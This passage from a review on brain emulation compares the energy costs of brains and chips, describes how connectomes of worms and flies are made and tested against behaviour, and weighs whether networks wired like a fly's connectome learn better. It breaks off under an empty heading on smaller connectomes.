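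Silicon has the same imbalance in a more extreme form. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives about 0.02 pJ for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1,300 pJ for fetching them from memory, about 64,000 times as much. Applied to every spike that passes through a synapse, these figures give

$$3.6 \times 10^{14} \times 0.02 \text{ pJ} \approx 7 \text{ watts for adding}$$

$$3.6 \times 10^{14} \times 1{,}300 \text{ pJ} \approx 470 \text{ kilowatts for fetching}$$

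A chip could do the additions alone on less power than a brain uses. Nearly all of its extra energy use comes from keeping synapses in a separate memory, so a flat chip that stored each weight beside the circuit that uses it could avoid most of that extra use without three-dimensional wiring.

| Event | Energy |
|---|---|
| Adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip | 0.02 pJ |
| One spike through one synapse, sharing all of the brain's energy | 0.056 pJ |
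| One 16-bit FLOP on an H100 at peak speed | 0.7 pJ |
| Sending 32 bits to another chip on the same board | 160 pJ |
| Fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory | 1,300 pJ |

Simulations can use far more energy than any of these figures. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* reports 2018 measurements on a model of a small piece of cortex. SpiNNaker, the Manchester machine that keeps memory close to its processors, used 5.9 million pJ per synaptic event, about the same as a conventional cluster. Another team had measured about 20,000 pJ, roughly 300 times less, on the same type of hardware with a different model, so no single number can represent the efficiency of neuromorphic hardware.

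Measuring energy per task instead of per synapse changes the result. Olin-Ammentorp divided the brain's 20 watts by a typical speaking rate of 200 words per minute and got 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on current or recent NVIDIA GPUs used less than that by batching, which shares each fetch of a weight among many users' requests. With only one user, the full energy of every fetch would go to that user's request. The brain is efficient without batching, and it also sees, hears and keeps a body alive while it talks, so 6 joules overstates what speech alone requires. Still, a machine can use no more energy than the brain on a valuable task, even if it uses more per synapse.

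Training takes additional energy. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a model with 10 billion parameters takes about as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years.

### Heat and stacking

Engineers could shorten the path to memory and run more wires through the middle by stacking chips. They already stack memory chips up to 12 layers high. Processors are much harder to stack because of their heat. Ten identical processors in a stack produce ten times the heat of one, but the stack's top surface is no larger. A solid shape's volume grows faster than its surface, which gives it more room for wires but also makes it harder to cool.

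Cannell says this is why GPUs are flat, and he explains the brain's slowness in a similar way. He estimates that hardware with the brain's efficiency and number of synapses would use about 10 watts at the brain's speed of roughly a thousand steps per second. That would rise to 10 kilowatts at a million steps per second and 10 megawatts at a billion. A thick machine would therefore overheat at full electronic speed, so a designer has to make it either slower or thinner.

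The tradeoff is real, although one of Cannell's illustrations exaggerates it. He calculates that a brain a tenth as wide with the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin. He assumes that heat leaves only by radiation, whereas in a living brain blood carries heat away from the interior. He also assumes that the full-sized brain has a surface of 0.01 square metres, about a fifth that of a one-litre sphere.

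*The Dimensionality Gap* proposes using slow, brain-like circuits to make stacking possible. Its design would have a billion artificial neurons in at least ten layers, run without a central clock, send long-distance signals by light, and use less than 500 watts in total. Nobody has built it, and the preprint lists cooling more than ten layers among the unsolved problems. Cannell is doubtful about using light on chips, because its wavelength makes optical parts about a thousand times larger than electronic ones. He estimates that a good optical link uses 5 pJ per bit and a wire about 0.1 pJ per bit for each millimetre. Light therefore saves energy only beyond about five centimetres, which would rule it out within a chip but not between chips.

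### Whether the brain is near its physical limits

Cannell argues that the brain is already close to the best energy efficiency that physics allows, at least for computers that don't rely on exotic methods such as reversible computing. If he is right, no flat or stacked machine of this kind could do the same work on much less energy. He starts from the least energy needed to keep one bit reliable, treats a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, and counts that energy once for each segment a bit passes through. This gives about 0.1 pJ per bit per millimetre, which is close to what real chip wires use. The same method gives 0.1 to 1 watt for all the brain's axons and dendrites.

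For synapses, he assumes that each spike requires an 8-bit multiplication. An analog device represents a number by the amount of charge that flows, and random variation in that amount limits its precision. He calculates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charged particles, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt. Since he puts the brain's energy budget at about 10 watts, he concludes that the brain is within a factor of ten or so of the limit.

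*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* invited others to test these claims. One commenter pointed out that a spike crossing a synapse involves about 10,000 transmitter molecules and thousands of ions, all of which the cell must then pump back, and couldn't see how such a wasteful process could be near a thermodynamic limit. Cannell replied that a synapse stores a weight, multiplies by it and updates it, and needs many particles to do so precisely. The commenter answered that this didn't explain why it needs so many.

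The disagreement is about how much precision the brain's work requires. Random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of particles, so each extra bit of precision requires four times as many particles. If synapses need only 5 bits, close to the 4.7 that Bartol and colleagues estimated, the minimum energy falls 64-fold and the brain looks much less efficient. Cannell chose 8 bits partly because artificial networks need about that much precision to learn, but nobody has shown that synapses do.

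Other estimates of how far the brain is from the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase a bit, vary even more. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the 3 watts the brain uses for computing and communication at only 1.26 times the limit. That figure assumes that the brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and that each one erases 128 bits, as if it worked with double-precision numbers. With Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 8 bits for each, 3 watts would be more than 100,000 times the limit. *The Dimensionality Gap* places synapses at 100 to 1,000 times the limit, but its own figure of 0.2 pJ per synaptic operation is nearly 70 million times the limit. Levy and Calvert find that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times the ideal minimum per bit. Most of this spread comes from different assumptions about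 what counts as a useful operation.

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Steven Byrnes rejects Cannell's claim that the energy lost in chip wires is almost as low as it will ever get. A signal raises the voltage of a whole wire, which takes energy proportional to the wire's capacitance and to the square of the voltage. A signal at a tenth of the voltage would therefore use a hundredth of the energy. Weaker signals are harder to detect quickly and reliably, so engineers may not achieve the full saving, but the wire itself doesn't impose the limit Cannell describes. Cannell's formula may match today's wires only because the voltages designers now use happen to give a similar number.

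*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* makes the more basic criticism that Carlsmith's figures are for modelling the brain's mechanisms, whereas Cannell needs the amount of computing the brain does to say how efficient it is. Without an agreed measure of the brain's output, a ratio of output to energy has no definite value. The brain could be close to the efficiency limit for building synapses but far from the limit for translating a sentence.

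Byrnes also doubts that energy efficiency matters much in practice. He argued in the prize thread that a machine with a person's abilities could use a thousand times the brain's 20 watts and still cost less to run than the minimum wage. Those 20 kilowatts would cost two dollars an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell largely agreed, but replied that efficiency is very important for robots and that all the world's electricity would support only about 250 million such machines. Both thought that chips would run out long before power. Fetching a brain's synapses one by one would take 470 kilowatts, or 47 dollars an hour at the same price, so Byrnes's argument works better for a machine that does a person's job in its own way than for one that copies a person's brain.

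## What a complete wiring diagram reveals about function

Estimates of what it would take to copy a brain onto chips assume that someone already has a map of its synapses. Nobody has one for a human brain, but researchers have finished such maps, called connectomes, for several small animals and can test what the maps let them predict. An engineer can work out exactly what a chip will do from its circuit diagram and the behavior of each component. Researchers can't do the same with a connectome because they don't fully understand how neurons and synapses behave.

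### How researchers make a connectome

Making a connectome destroys the brain. Researchers preserve the tissue, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them, usually with an electron microscope. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons) describes images of 25 to 50 megapixels in which each pixel represents a cube of tissue about 15 nanometres wide. At that resolution, imaging a cubic millimetre of brain produces about 300 trillion pixels. Software aligns millions of these images into one volume and traces each neuron through them. It sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or merges several neurons into one, and people have to find and correct these errors by hand, which takes more labour than any other step.

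The roundworm *C. elegans* was the first animal with a complete connectome. The review *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) reports that the work took a decade and that researchers traced the neurons on printed images with felt-tip pens. By October 2025 there were eleven whole-brain maps, nine of worms and two of fruit flies. Schons estimates that mapping costs about $100 per neuron for animals with fewer than a million neurons and more than $1,000 per neuron for mice.

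In 2024 a consortium published FlyWire, a map of an adult female fly's brain with 139,255 neurons (许, 2026, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a Chinese news report). FlyWire does not include the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the neurons that move its legs and wings. In 2026 *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* presented the first map to join an adult fly's brain and nerve cord, again from a female. That September another team published a map of a male's whole central nervous system. It has 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, according to *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), which documents a hobby project built on the male map. A connection here joins one neuron to another and may contain many synapses.

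| Map | Neurons | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, nervous system | 302 | several thousand synapses |
| Female fruit fly, brain (FlyWire) | 139,255 | about 50 million synapses |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | about 166,700 | 25.6 million connections |
| Zebrafish larva, brain | about 100,000 | 0.058 cubic millimetres |
| Mouse, part of the visual cortex | – | 1 cubic millimetre |
| Human, piece of cortex | – | about 1 cubic millimetre |

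The mouse and human samples are fragments of whole brains. A cubic millimetre is roughly a millionth of a human brain, and many of the axons in it come from cells outside the sample. Researchers are discussing a map of the whole mouse brain, which Kyllmann and Keesey expect to need about an exabyte of storage (a million terabytes). Mapping the brain's roughly 70 million neurons at the present price of more than $1,000 each would cost over $70 billion, so the plan depends on making the process much cheaper.

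### What the map leaves out

A connectome records the shape of each neuron, its partners, and the number and position of the synapses between them, but not how strong those synapses are. Modellers usually assume that a connection with twice as many synapses is twice as strong, but Kyllmann and Keesey warn that the relationship is poorly understood and may not be proportional.

A wiring diagram often doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. Software can predict from a synapse's appearance which chemical it releases, but the predictions contain errors, and the same chemical can have either effect. In flies, for example, the effect of glutamate depends on the receptor on the receiving cell. Some mammalian neurons release both an excitatory and an inhibitory chemical.

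Most maps also omit the direct electrical contacts between neurons. They don't show how easily each neuron fires, how quickly it responds, or the chemicals that neurons release into the surrounding tissue. A connectome records one animal's brain at one moment. Researchers can't map the same brain again a week later to see what has changed, and brains differ between animals of the same species. When researchers compared FlyWire with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain, they could not reliably find about a third of the earlier map's cell types in FlyWire.

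### A processor with a complete wiring diagram

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested what neuroscientists could learn if their data were perfect. They studied the 6502, an early microprocessor. Enthusiasts had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced its circuits using software and human checking, much as connectome researchers do. This gave them the connections among all 3,510 transistors and a transistor-level simulation that could run the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording treated the games as three behaviours of one animal.

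Neuroscientists often study a part of the brain by finding out what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording did the same with every transistor, removing one at a time and checking whether the chip could still start each of three games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games but not for others. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of them were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

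The other methods they borrowed from neuroscience found real patterns but explained little.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", including one that stores the chip's state | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors with a strong preference for certain brightnesses | None of the five examples shown was directly involved in setting brightness |
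| Averaging activity across a region | Rhythms that look like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Inferring influence from which region's activity predicts another's | The registers, which hold numbers in use, affect the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator also affects the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | The clock, and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip processes information |

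Part of this failure comes from studying a general-purpose chip. All three games run on the same wiring, so there was no *Donkey Kong* circuit to find, whereas flies do have circuits for particular behaviours. Jonas and Kording accept that removing transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as one addition. They also studied only the start-up of each game. But most other differences should have made the chip easier to understand than a brain. Its parts are all of one type and behave deterministically, and the researchers could observe all of them at every moment.

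Kyllmann and Keesey cite Jonas and Kording's study in support of connectomes, arguing that nobody could reverse-engineer a processor without its wiring diagram. Jonas and Kording themselves call the chip's connectome the crucial first step towards simulating it.

That simulation is exact because engineers know precisely how a transistor responds to its inputs. The program can calculate the voltage on every wire from the wiring and that rule, without any description of adders or registers. Researchers could likewise use a connectome to reproduce a brain without understanding how it works, but only if they also knew how each neuron responds to its inputs.

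### How signals travel in the worm

The worm is the best animal for checking a connectome against a working nervous system, because it has few neurons and researchers have mapped several individuals. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, genetically altered worms so that a pulse of light could activate a neuron and active neurons glowed. They activated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

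The researchers then built a model from the connectome to predict the responses. They set connection strengths from synapse counts and used gene activity to infer which connections excite and which inhibit. They also included indirect routes, since activating one neuron can affect another through the neurons between them.

Directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other than neurons several steps apart, and pairs with a larger response predicted from the wiring tended to have a larger measured response. But many directly connected pairs showed no effect, and some pairs with almost no predicted response had a large measured one. Overall, the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair.

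Wrong guesses about the strength and sign of the synapses explain only part of this mismatch. When the team fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding connections missing from the map, the agreement improved but was still poor. It was also better, but still poor, in mutant worms that can't release certain chemicals outside their synapses. These chemicals include neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that diffuse to other cells. The team identified 53 pairs of neurons that appear to communicate only in this way, sometimes in less than a second.

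The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet activating it made many other neurons respond. The model predicted that three types of neuron would not respond, but they responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* has since presented a separate draft map of this peptide signalling, made by matching the neurons that make each peptide with those that have a receptor for it. The resulting network is dense, and several of its hubs are neurons that researchers had barely studied.

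The worms were not entirely normal, since the genetic changes slowed their crawling to about a seventh of its usual speed, and the team held them still during the recordings. The model's assumptions about timing could also be wrong, though the responses to RID don't depend on the model. Diffusing peptides may matter more in a worm a millimetre long than in a larger brain, where they have to travel further. The result shows that a small, thoroughly mapped nervous system can behave quite differently than one would expect from its wiring diagram, but it doesn't show that synaptic maps will be equally poor guides in every animal.

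The crab stomach circuit described earlier poses a related problem, because very different settings can give nearly the same rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed this by simulating more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model. Knowing the wiring and the rhythm therefore isn't enough to work out the strengths of the connections. The same wiring can also support different patterns of activity, because neuromodulators can strengthen some connections and weaken others.

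### Predicting how a fly feeds and grooms

After the worm, the results in flies are surprisingly good. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of the FlyWire brain as identical leaky integrate-and-fire units, the same simple type that the Fudan team used. They took the synapse counts from the map and the signs from software predictions of each neuron's chemical. If neuron $j$ has $n$ synapses onto neuron $i$, a spike in $j$ gives $i$ a push of

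$$w = \pm\, n \times 0.275 \text{ millivolts}$$

where the sign is positive for an excitatory neuron and negative for an inhibitory one. A connection with 20 synapses therefore gives a push of 5.5 millivolts, which fades over a few milliseconds. A neuron fires when its voltage rises 7 millivolts above its resting level. The figure of 0.275 was the only number the team had to choose for itself, and the other settings came from earlier measurements and models of flies. The model did not learn anything.

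A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every simulation. After they shuffled the connection weights, it fired in only one simulation out of 100. The model's behaviour therefore depends on the fly's own pattern of connections.

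To test the model more broadly, researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and compared the results with the model's predictions.

| | Proboscis extended | No extension |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but only 14 types had any effect, so predicting "no extension" every time would have been right 87% of the time. The model's positive predictions are more impressive, since 10 of the 11 were correct. Of all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% were right, compared with 84% when this experiment is excluded.

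The model also predicted that one group of taste neurons, which respond to low levels of salt, would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating very sweet food. Experiments confirmed both points, although biologists had thought these neurons helped attract flies to food. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Those counts suggest that both groups would activate the cell, but the model predicted that only the first would, and recordings confirmed this. The second group also excites inhibitory neurons that, in the model, cancel its effect.

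Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron that has no other input changes nothing. This is probably why the model missed a neuron that seems to trigger feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also failed on a neuron that appears to work through neuropeptides, much like the missing signals in the worm. Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate, and they chose circuits with well-defined inputs and outputs and many earlier experiments to compare with. The model's high rate of correct predictions may therefore not extend to circuits that depend on constant background activity, slow chemical signals or precise timing.

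### Adding knowledge of the task

Another way to deal with missing cell properties is to find values that make the network perform its task. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, all based on partial maps of the region. The researchers assumed that the wiring repeats regularly across the eye and that all neurons of one type behave alike. This left 734 unknown numbers, two for each cell type and one for each type of connection. Without a connectome, they would have had to estimate over a million.

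The team set those numbers by training the network to detect motion in video, without using any recordings from real neurons. They repeated the training 50 times from different starting points and compared the ten most successful models with 26 published studies of the fly's visual system. Biologists had already established whether 32 of the cell types respond more to brightening or dimming light. The typical prediction across the models was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5, the two families of neurons that detect the direction of motion.

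The team then removed parts of this information and found that the model needed both the detailed wiring and training on the task to predict well. With the full connectome but random cell properties, it still predicted the preference for brighter or dimmer light, but did badly on direction. With training but only a general outline of which cell types connect, its predictions were poor.

Even together, the wiring diagram and the training task left some questions open. One subtype of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies. In the trained models, it preferred upward motion in one group, downward motion in another, and neither in a third. The models with the correct preference made the fewest errors on the task, but those with the opposite preference were only 0.4% worse. Measuring this one cell type in a living fly is enough to choose between the groups. In the correct group, two other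 cell types that feed into this one also behave as they do in real flies.

Lappalainen and colleagues think their method works partly because the fly's neurons connect to few of their possible partners. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, treating one network as the "brain" and training a second that was given the same connections but not their strengths. When only 10% of the possible connections existed, the activity of matching neurons in the two networks had a typical correlation of 0.85. With 80% it fell to 0.38. When they also gave the second network a rough estimate of each connection's strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the wiring was. Better measurements of synaptic strength could therefore help greatly in brains with denser circuits.

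This approach requires researchers to know what a circuit is for. Motion detection in flies is among the best-understood computations in neuroscience, and few other circuits have such a clear function.

### How many neurons to record

Recordings from some neurons can make up for not knowing how each neuron changes the signals it receives. Suppose a signal of strength 1 passes through neuron A and then neuron B, and each multiplies it by a fixed amount. If the output is 6, A might double the signal and B triple it, or A might leave it unchanged and B multiply it by six. The wiring and the output are the same in both cases. If a recording shows a signal of 2 leaving A, then B must triple it, even though nobody has recorded from B.

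Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar developed a general theory of when a connectome determines neural activity in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They simulated a teacher network, which stands for a real brain, and a student network with the same connections but different cell properties, which learns to reproduce the teacher's activity. They found that two networks with the same connectome often differ in their internal activity even when they perform the same task. But recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons can be enough to make the student's activity match, according to the summary of their work in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*.

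The percentage of neurons that must be recorded will vary between brains. Fewer recordings should be enough where many neurons are active together, because each recording then carries information about many other neurons. The theory is still encouraging for large brains, because with a connectome researchers need to find only a few properties of each cell, not the strength of every connection.

However, this approach depends on the student being the right kind of model. More recordings cannot correct a model that has no way to represent an important signal. In the worm, Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths of the known connections to responses from almost every neuron in the head, and their model still performed poorly.

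Recordings are also hard to get. Schons estimates that the best recordings with single-cell resolution cover about half of a worm's neurons and 80% of a zebrafish larva's, but only about 2% of a mouse's and 1% of a fly's. The zebrafish larva now also has a connectome, so it may be the best vertebrate in which to test the theory.

In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) built a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex from its wiring map, measurements of individual cells and synapses, and recordings of activity. They trained the model only on brief responses to moving stripes, but it also responded realistically to natural scenes. Predictions of this type don't always require a connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues' report on brain emulation describes a model that learned from 900 minutes of recordings of mouse visual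 cortex and predicted how individual neurons would respond to new images, without any wiring data. Because this model's connections aren't the mouse's, it is less suited to predicting the effect of removing a particular synapse.

### Connectomes with bodies

The release of the male fly map in 2026 led to many home experiments, including simulated fly brains that seemed to play video games. *Fly Rig Anatomy* describes a simulated nervous system that has a webcam for eyes and a small walking machine for a body, and runs faster than real time on an ordinary gaming graphics card. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) concludes that most of the demonstrations whose code was available don't show a complete loop from sensing to movement. The fly that appeared to play the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had trained too heavily on one song, could not play others and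 made little use of what it saw.

Realistic movement is weak evidence even in more careful work. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three colleagues connected the connectome of a worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly's body. The worm's neurons received signals from the fly's senses, and a trained artificial network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The resulting model walked very much like a fly. They call it biologically meaningless and built it as a warning that the trained network can make up for almost anything wrong with the connectome. Simulated flies can also move well without a connectome. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review, describes a model in which an ordinary trained network makes a detailed fly body walk and fly.

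Comparing a model's neural activity with the animal's is a harder test. At a conference in November 2026, Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus presented a model that connects the map of the nerve cord to a digital fly. The team reportedly linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that control it, and linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to their neurons. When the team cued the digital fly to walk left or right, the model neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity patterns similar to those in living flies. Activating the same neurons while the digital fly walked forward made it turn.

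Researchers can also make a prediction before doing the experiment. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a simulation of the male nerve cord that identified three neurons that can together generate the rhythm of walking. The simulation also predicted that a different command neuron, DNb08, would produce rhythmic leg movements, which nobody had tested. When researchers activated DNb08 in living flies, the flies moved their legs rhythmically, in a pattern distinct from walking.

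## Whether networks wired like a fly brain learn better

Researchers have begun to use connectomes as designs for artificial networks, as well as to predict what animals do. They keep the animal's wiring, train the strengths of the connections, and give the network tasks unrelated to a fly's life, such as adding two numbers. If brain-like wiring helps a network learn, this network should learn better than one of the same size with different wiring.

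### How to test a wiring pattern

The connectome serves as a list of permitted connections. Where the fly has a connection from one neuron to another, the artificial network has a weight that training can adjust. Where the fly has none, the weight stays at zero. In one recent version, all the neurons update together at each step:

$$h_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(u_t + W h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ lists the activity of every neuron at step $t$, $u_t$ is the input, $W$ holds the weights, and tanh squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. Each neuron keeps half its old activity and takes the other half from its inputs. The connectome determines which entries of $W$ can be nonzero.

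Good performance by a network wired like a fly brain is, on its own, little evidence that the wiring helps. Training can make up for wiring that has nothing to do with the task, as Tuthill and three colleagues showed when they trained a network with a worm's connectome to make a fly's body walk. Researchers therefore train a second network with different wiring and compare the two. The result depends heavily on what the second network shares with the first.

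The simplest control is a network with the same number of neurons and connections as the fly's, but with the connections placed at random. Nearly all neurons in a random network have about the average number of partners, while some of a fly's neurons have far more than others. If the network with the fly's wiring learns better than this control, those few highly connected neurons could be the whole reason.

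Degree-preserving rewiring controls for the number of connections each neuron has. A program picks two connections, such as A to B and C to D, and swaps their targets to give A to D and C to B. Every neuron still sends and receives as many connections as before, but after enough swaps, even highly connected neurons have almost entirely different partners. If a network with the fly's wiring still learns better than the rewired one, the advantage must come from which neurons connect to which, beyond the number of connections each one has.

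### An advantage that disappeared

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) shows how much the choice of control can matter. Dhiman used Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's motion-detecting circuit, which has 734 adjustable numbers. The task was to identify which of six directions an edge was moving in. Dhiman compared the networks after five and ten training steps, each of which adjusts the numbers once.

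The initial comparison gave the fly's wiring an advantage. Both networks started from a saved copy of a network already trained with that wiring, so the random network began with settings suited to the fly's connections rather than its own. After five steps, the fly-wired network had an error of 0.514, compared with 0.698 for the random network, whose neurons were also nearly three times as active.

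The table shows the results as Dhiman made the comparison fairer. Each figure is the control network's value minus the fly network's, so a positive difference in error favours the fly's wiring.

| Starting weights | Control network | Error, 5 steps | Error, 10 steps | Activity, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already trained on fly wiring | Random | 0.184 | 0.058 | 1.206 |
| New random weights | Random | −0.002 | −0.002 | 0.032 |
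| New random weights | Degree-preserving | 0.0003 | −0.002 | −0.011 |

Starting both networks from new random weights removed the difference in error. Degree-preserving rewiring then removed the small remaining difference in activity. Dhiman repeated the last comparison with five rewired networks and three sets of starting weights for each. The average error was 0.517 for the rewired networks and 0.516 for the fly's.

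This is a good reason to distrust any study that gives the fly network a head start. It is much weaker evidence that wiring makes no difference, because the networks may have barely begun to learn. The correct answer for each video is a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of the direction of motion. A network that ignored the video and always answered zero would have an average squared error of 0.5 per coordinate, almost the same as the errors Dhiman measured. (Dhiman's formula adds the two errors, which would make that baseline 1, but standard software averages them.)

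### Addition and a hundred-word language

In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) trained their networks for much longer. They used the map of a male fly's whole central nervous system and gave each of its 25.6 million connections its own trainable weight. They ignored the map's synapse counts and started every weight at a random value. The input and output links stayed fixed, so all the learning had to happen in the connections taken from the map.

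The first task was to add two whole numbers with a sum of at most 100. There are 5,151 such problems, and the team set aside 792 for the final test. It put each problem and its reverse, such as 38 + 45 and 45 + 38, in the same set, so a network could not answer a test problem by memorizing its reverse. Each network received the digits through fixed sets of neurons, and after 64 updates the most active of 101 output groups gave the answer.

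The second task used descriptions of touches and other sensations on a fly's legs, written with a vocabulary of 100 words. Signals entered the network through the 2,837 neurons that carry sensations from the legs in a real fly. In one example, strong pressure on the right middle leg comes before weak movement on the right front leg, and the network has to learn a sentence that describes the events in that order.

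The team tested the network on pairs of sensations that had not occurred together in training, and also played each pair in reverse. Each pair therefore gave two scenes and two descriptions, and the network assigned a probability to each description for each scene. It passed only if both correct matches had higher probabilities than both incorrect ones. Any two of the four probabilities could be the highest, which makes six possible combinations, so random probabilities would pass one time in six, or 16.7%.

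| Test | Fly wiring | Rewired | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 92.8% | 67.9% | 4 fly; 8 on 3 rewired networks |
| Language, four placements of word inputs and outputs | 61.6% | 44.2% | 4 fly; 16 on 4 rewired networks |
| Language, one placement | 71.4% | 46.6% | 1 fly; 20 on 20 rewired networks |

In the last comparison, the network with the fly's wiring scored highest of the 21 networks, and the best rewired network scored 58.9%. If the fly's wiring were no different from the rewired versions, it would still come first about one time in 21. Its score was about 3.5 standard deviations above the rewired average, which is stronger evidence than its rank.

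The networks did use the sensations. When the team gave them signals from a different scene, the fly network's score fell from 60.9% to 19.3% on the subset of scenes tested. But they learned unevenly. In a separate test, the fly network picked the right description 59% of the time for changes in how long a sensation lasted, and only 4% of the time for changes in speed.

The fly's wiring made the networks more accurate, but the rewired networks also learned roughly how to add. About a third of their answers were wrong, but their average error was only 0.4, so at least three-quarters of the wrong answers were off by exactly one.

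### Why the two studies disagree

Cho and colleagues shuffled the wiring far more thoroughly than Dhiman did. They made five swaps per connection, which left only 0.6% of the fly's connections in place. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps, or about 0.17 per connection. Each swap changes two connections, so at least two-thirds of Dhiman's rewired network was still the fly's own wiring.

However, too little shuffling can't be the main reason Dhiman found no difference in error. The completely random network shared almost none of the fly's connections, yet it also did as well as the fly network once both started from new weights. The short training is a likelier reason. Dhiman stopped after ten steps at most, while Cho and colleagues allowed up to 100 passes through all the training sums. A difference in what networks can eventually learn may not show up that early.

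The number of adjustable weights could also matter. In Dhiman's network, many connections share each of the 734 numbers, so training can't adjust one connection without changing others. Cho and colleagues' networks could adjust every connection separately, so they might make better use of a helpful wiring pattern. Training the motion-detecting network fully, with thoroughly shuffled wiring as the control, would help separate these explanations.

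Dhiman's main criticism does not apply to the later study, which used new random weights and degree-preserving rewiring throughout. The two results are compatible if fly wiring gives no advantage in the first few steps but helps later.

### What in the wiring might help

One possible explanation for the advantage is two-way connections. In the fly, 30% of connections have a counterpart in the opposite direction, compared with 0.5% after rewiring. Two-way connections form short loops, and activity circulating in a loop can outlast the input that started it. That would help in the language task, where a network has to retain one sensation while it receives the next. In the addition task, though, the numbers stay on the input throughout, so better memory doesn't obviously explain the advantage there.

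Rewiring also shortened the routes from the leg neurons to the outputs, from an average of 2.6 connections to 1.4. This can't explain the addition result either, because the inputs in that task went to randomly chosen neurons. Access to the outputs doesn't explain the difference, since signals could reach every output neuron in both kinds of network. A higher topological dimension is also an unlikely cause, because shuffling usually raises it.

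Rewiring removes two-way connections and also breaks up clusters and larger communities of neurons, so the present results can't separate their effects. Cho and colleagues suggest controls that keep one of these properties and shuffle the rest. If a network that kept only the two-way connections did as well as the fly's, designers could use that feature without copying the rest of the fly's wiring.

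Chance in training also affects the scores. The four addition runs with fly wiring scored 97%, 96%, 99% and 79%, although only the starting weights differed. All four beat the best rewired run, which scored 72%. In the language task, one rewired network scored 59% from one set of starting weights and 38% from another. That 21-point gap is nearly as wide as the range across all 20 rewired networks, so much of the variation among them may be due to training rather than wiring. The fly's wiring scored between 68% and 73% in three runs, above every rewired result.

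The training settings may also have favoured the fly's wiring. Cho and colleagues developed them with one placement of the word inputs and outputs, and the wiring's lead was largest there, at 26 percentage points. At the other three placements the lead was 12 to 16 points. The fly's wiring still beat all four rewired networks each time. The 21-network ranking used only the first placement. Different networks can need different settings to learn well, so a fairer test would tune the settings for the rewired networks too.

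All of these results come from the connectome of one fly.

### Smaller connectomes and fixed networks

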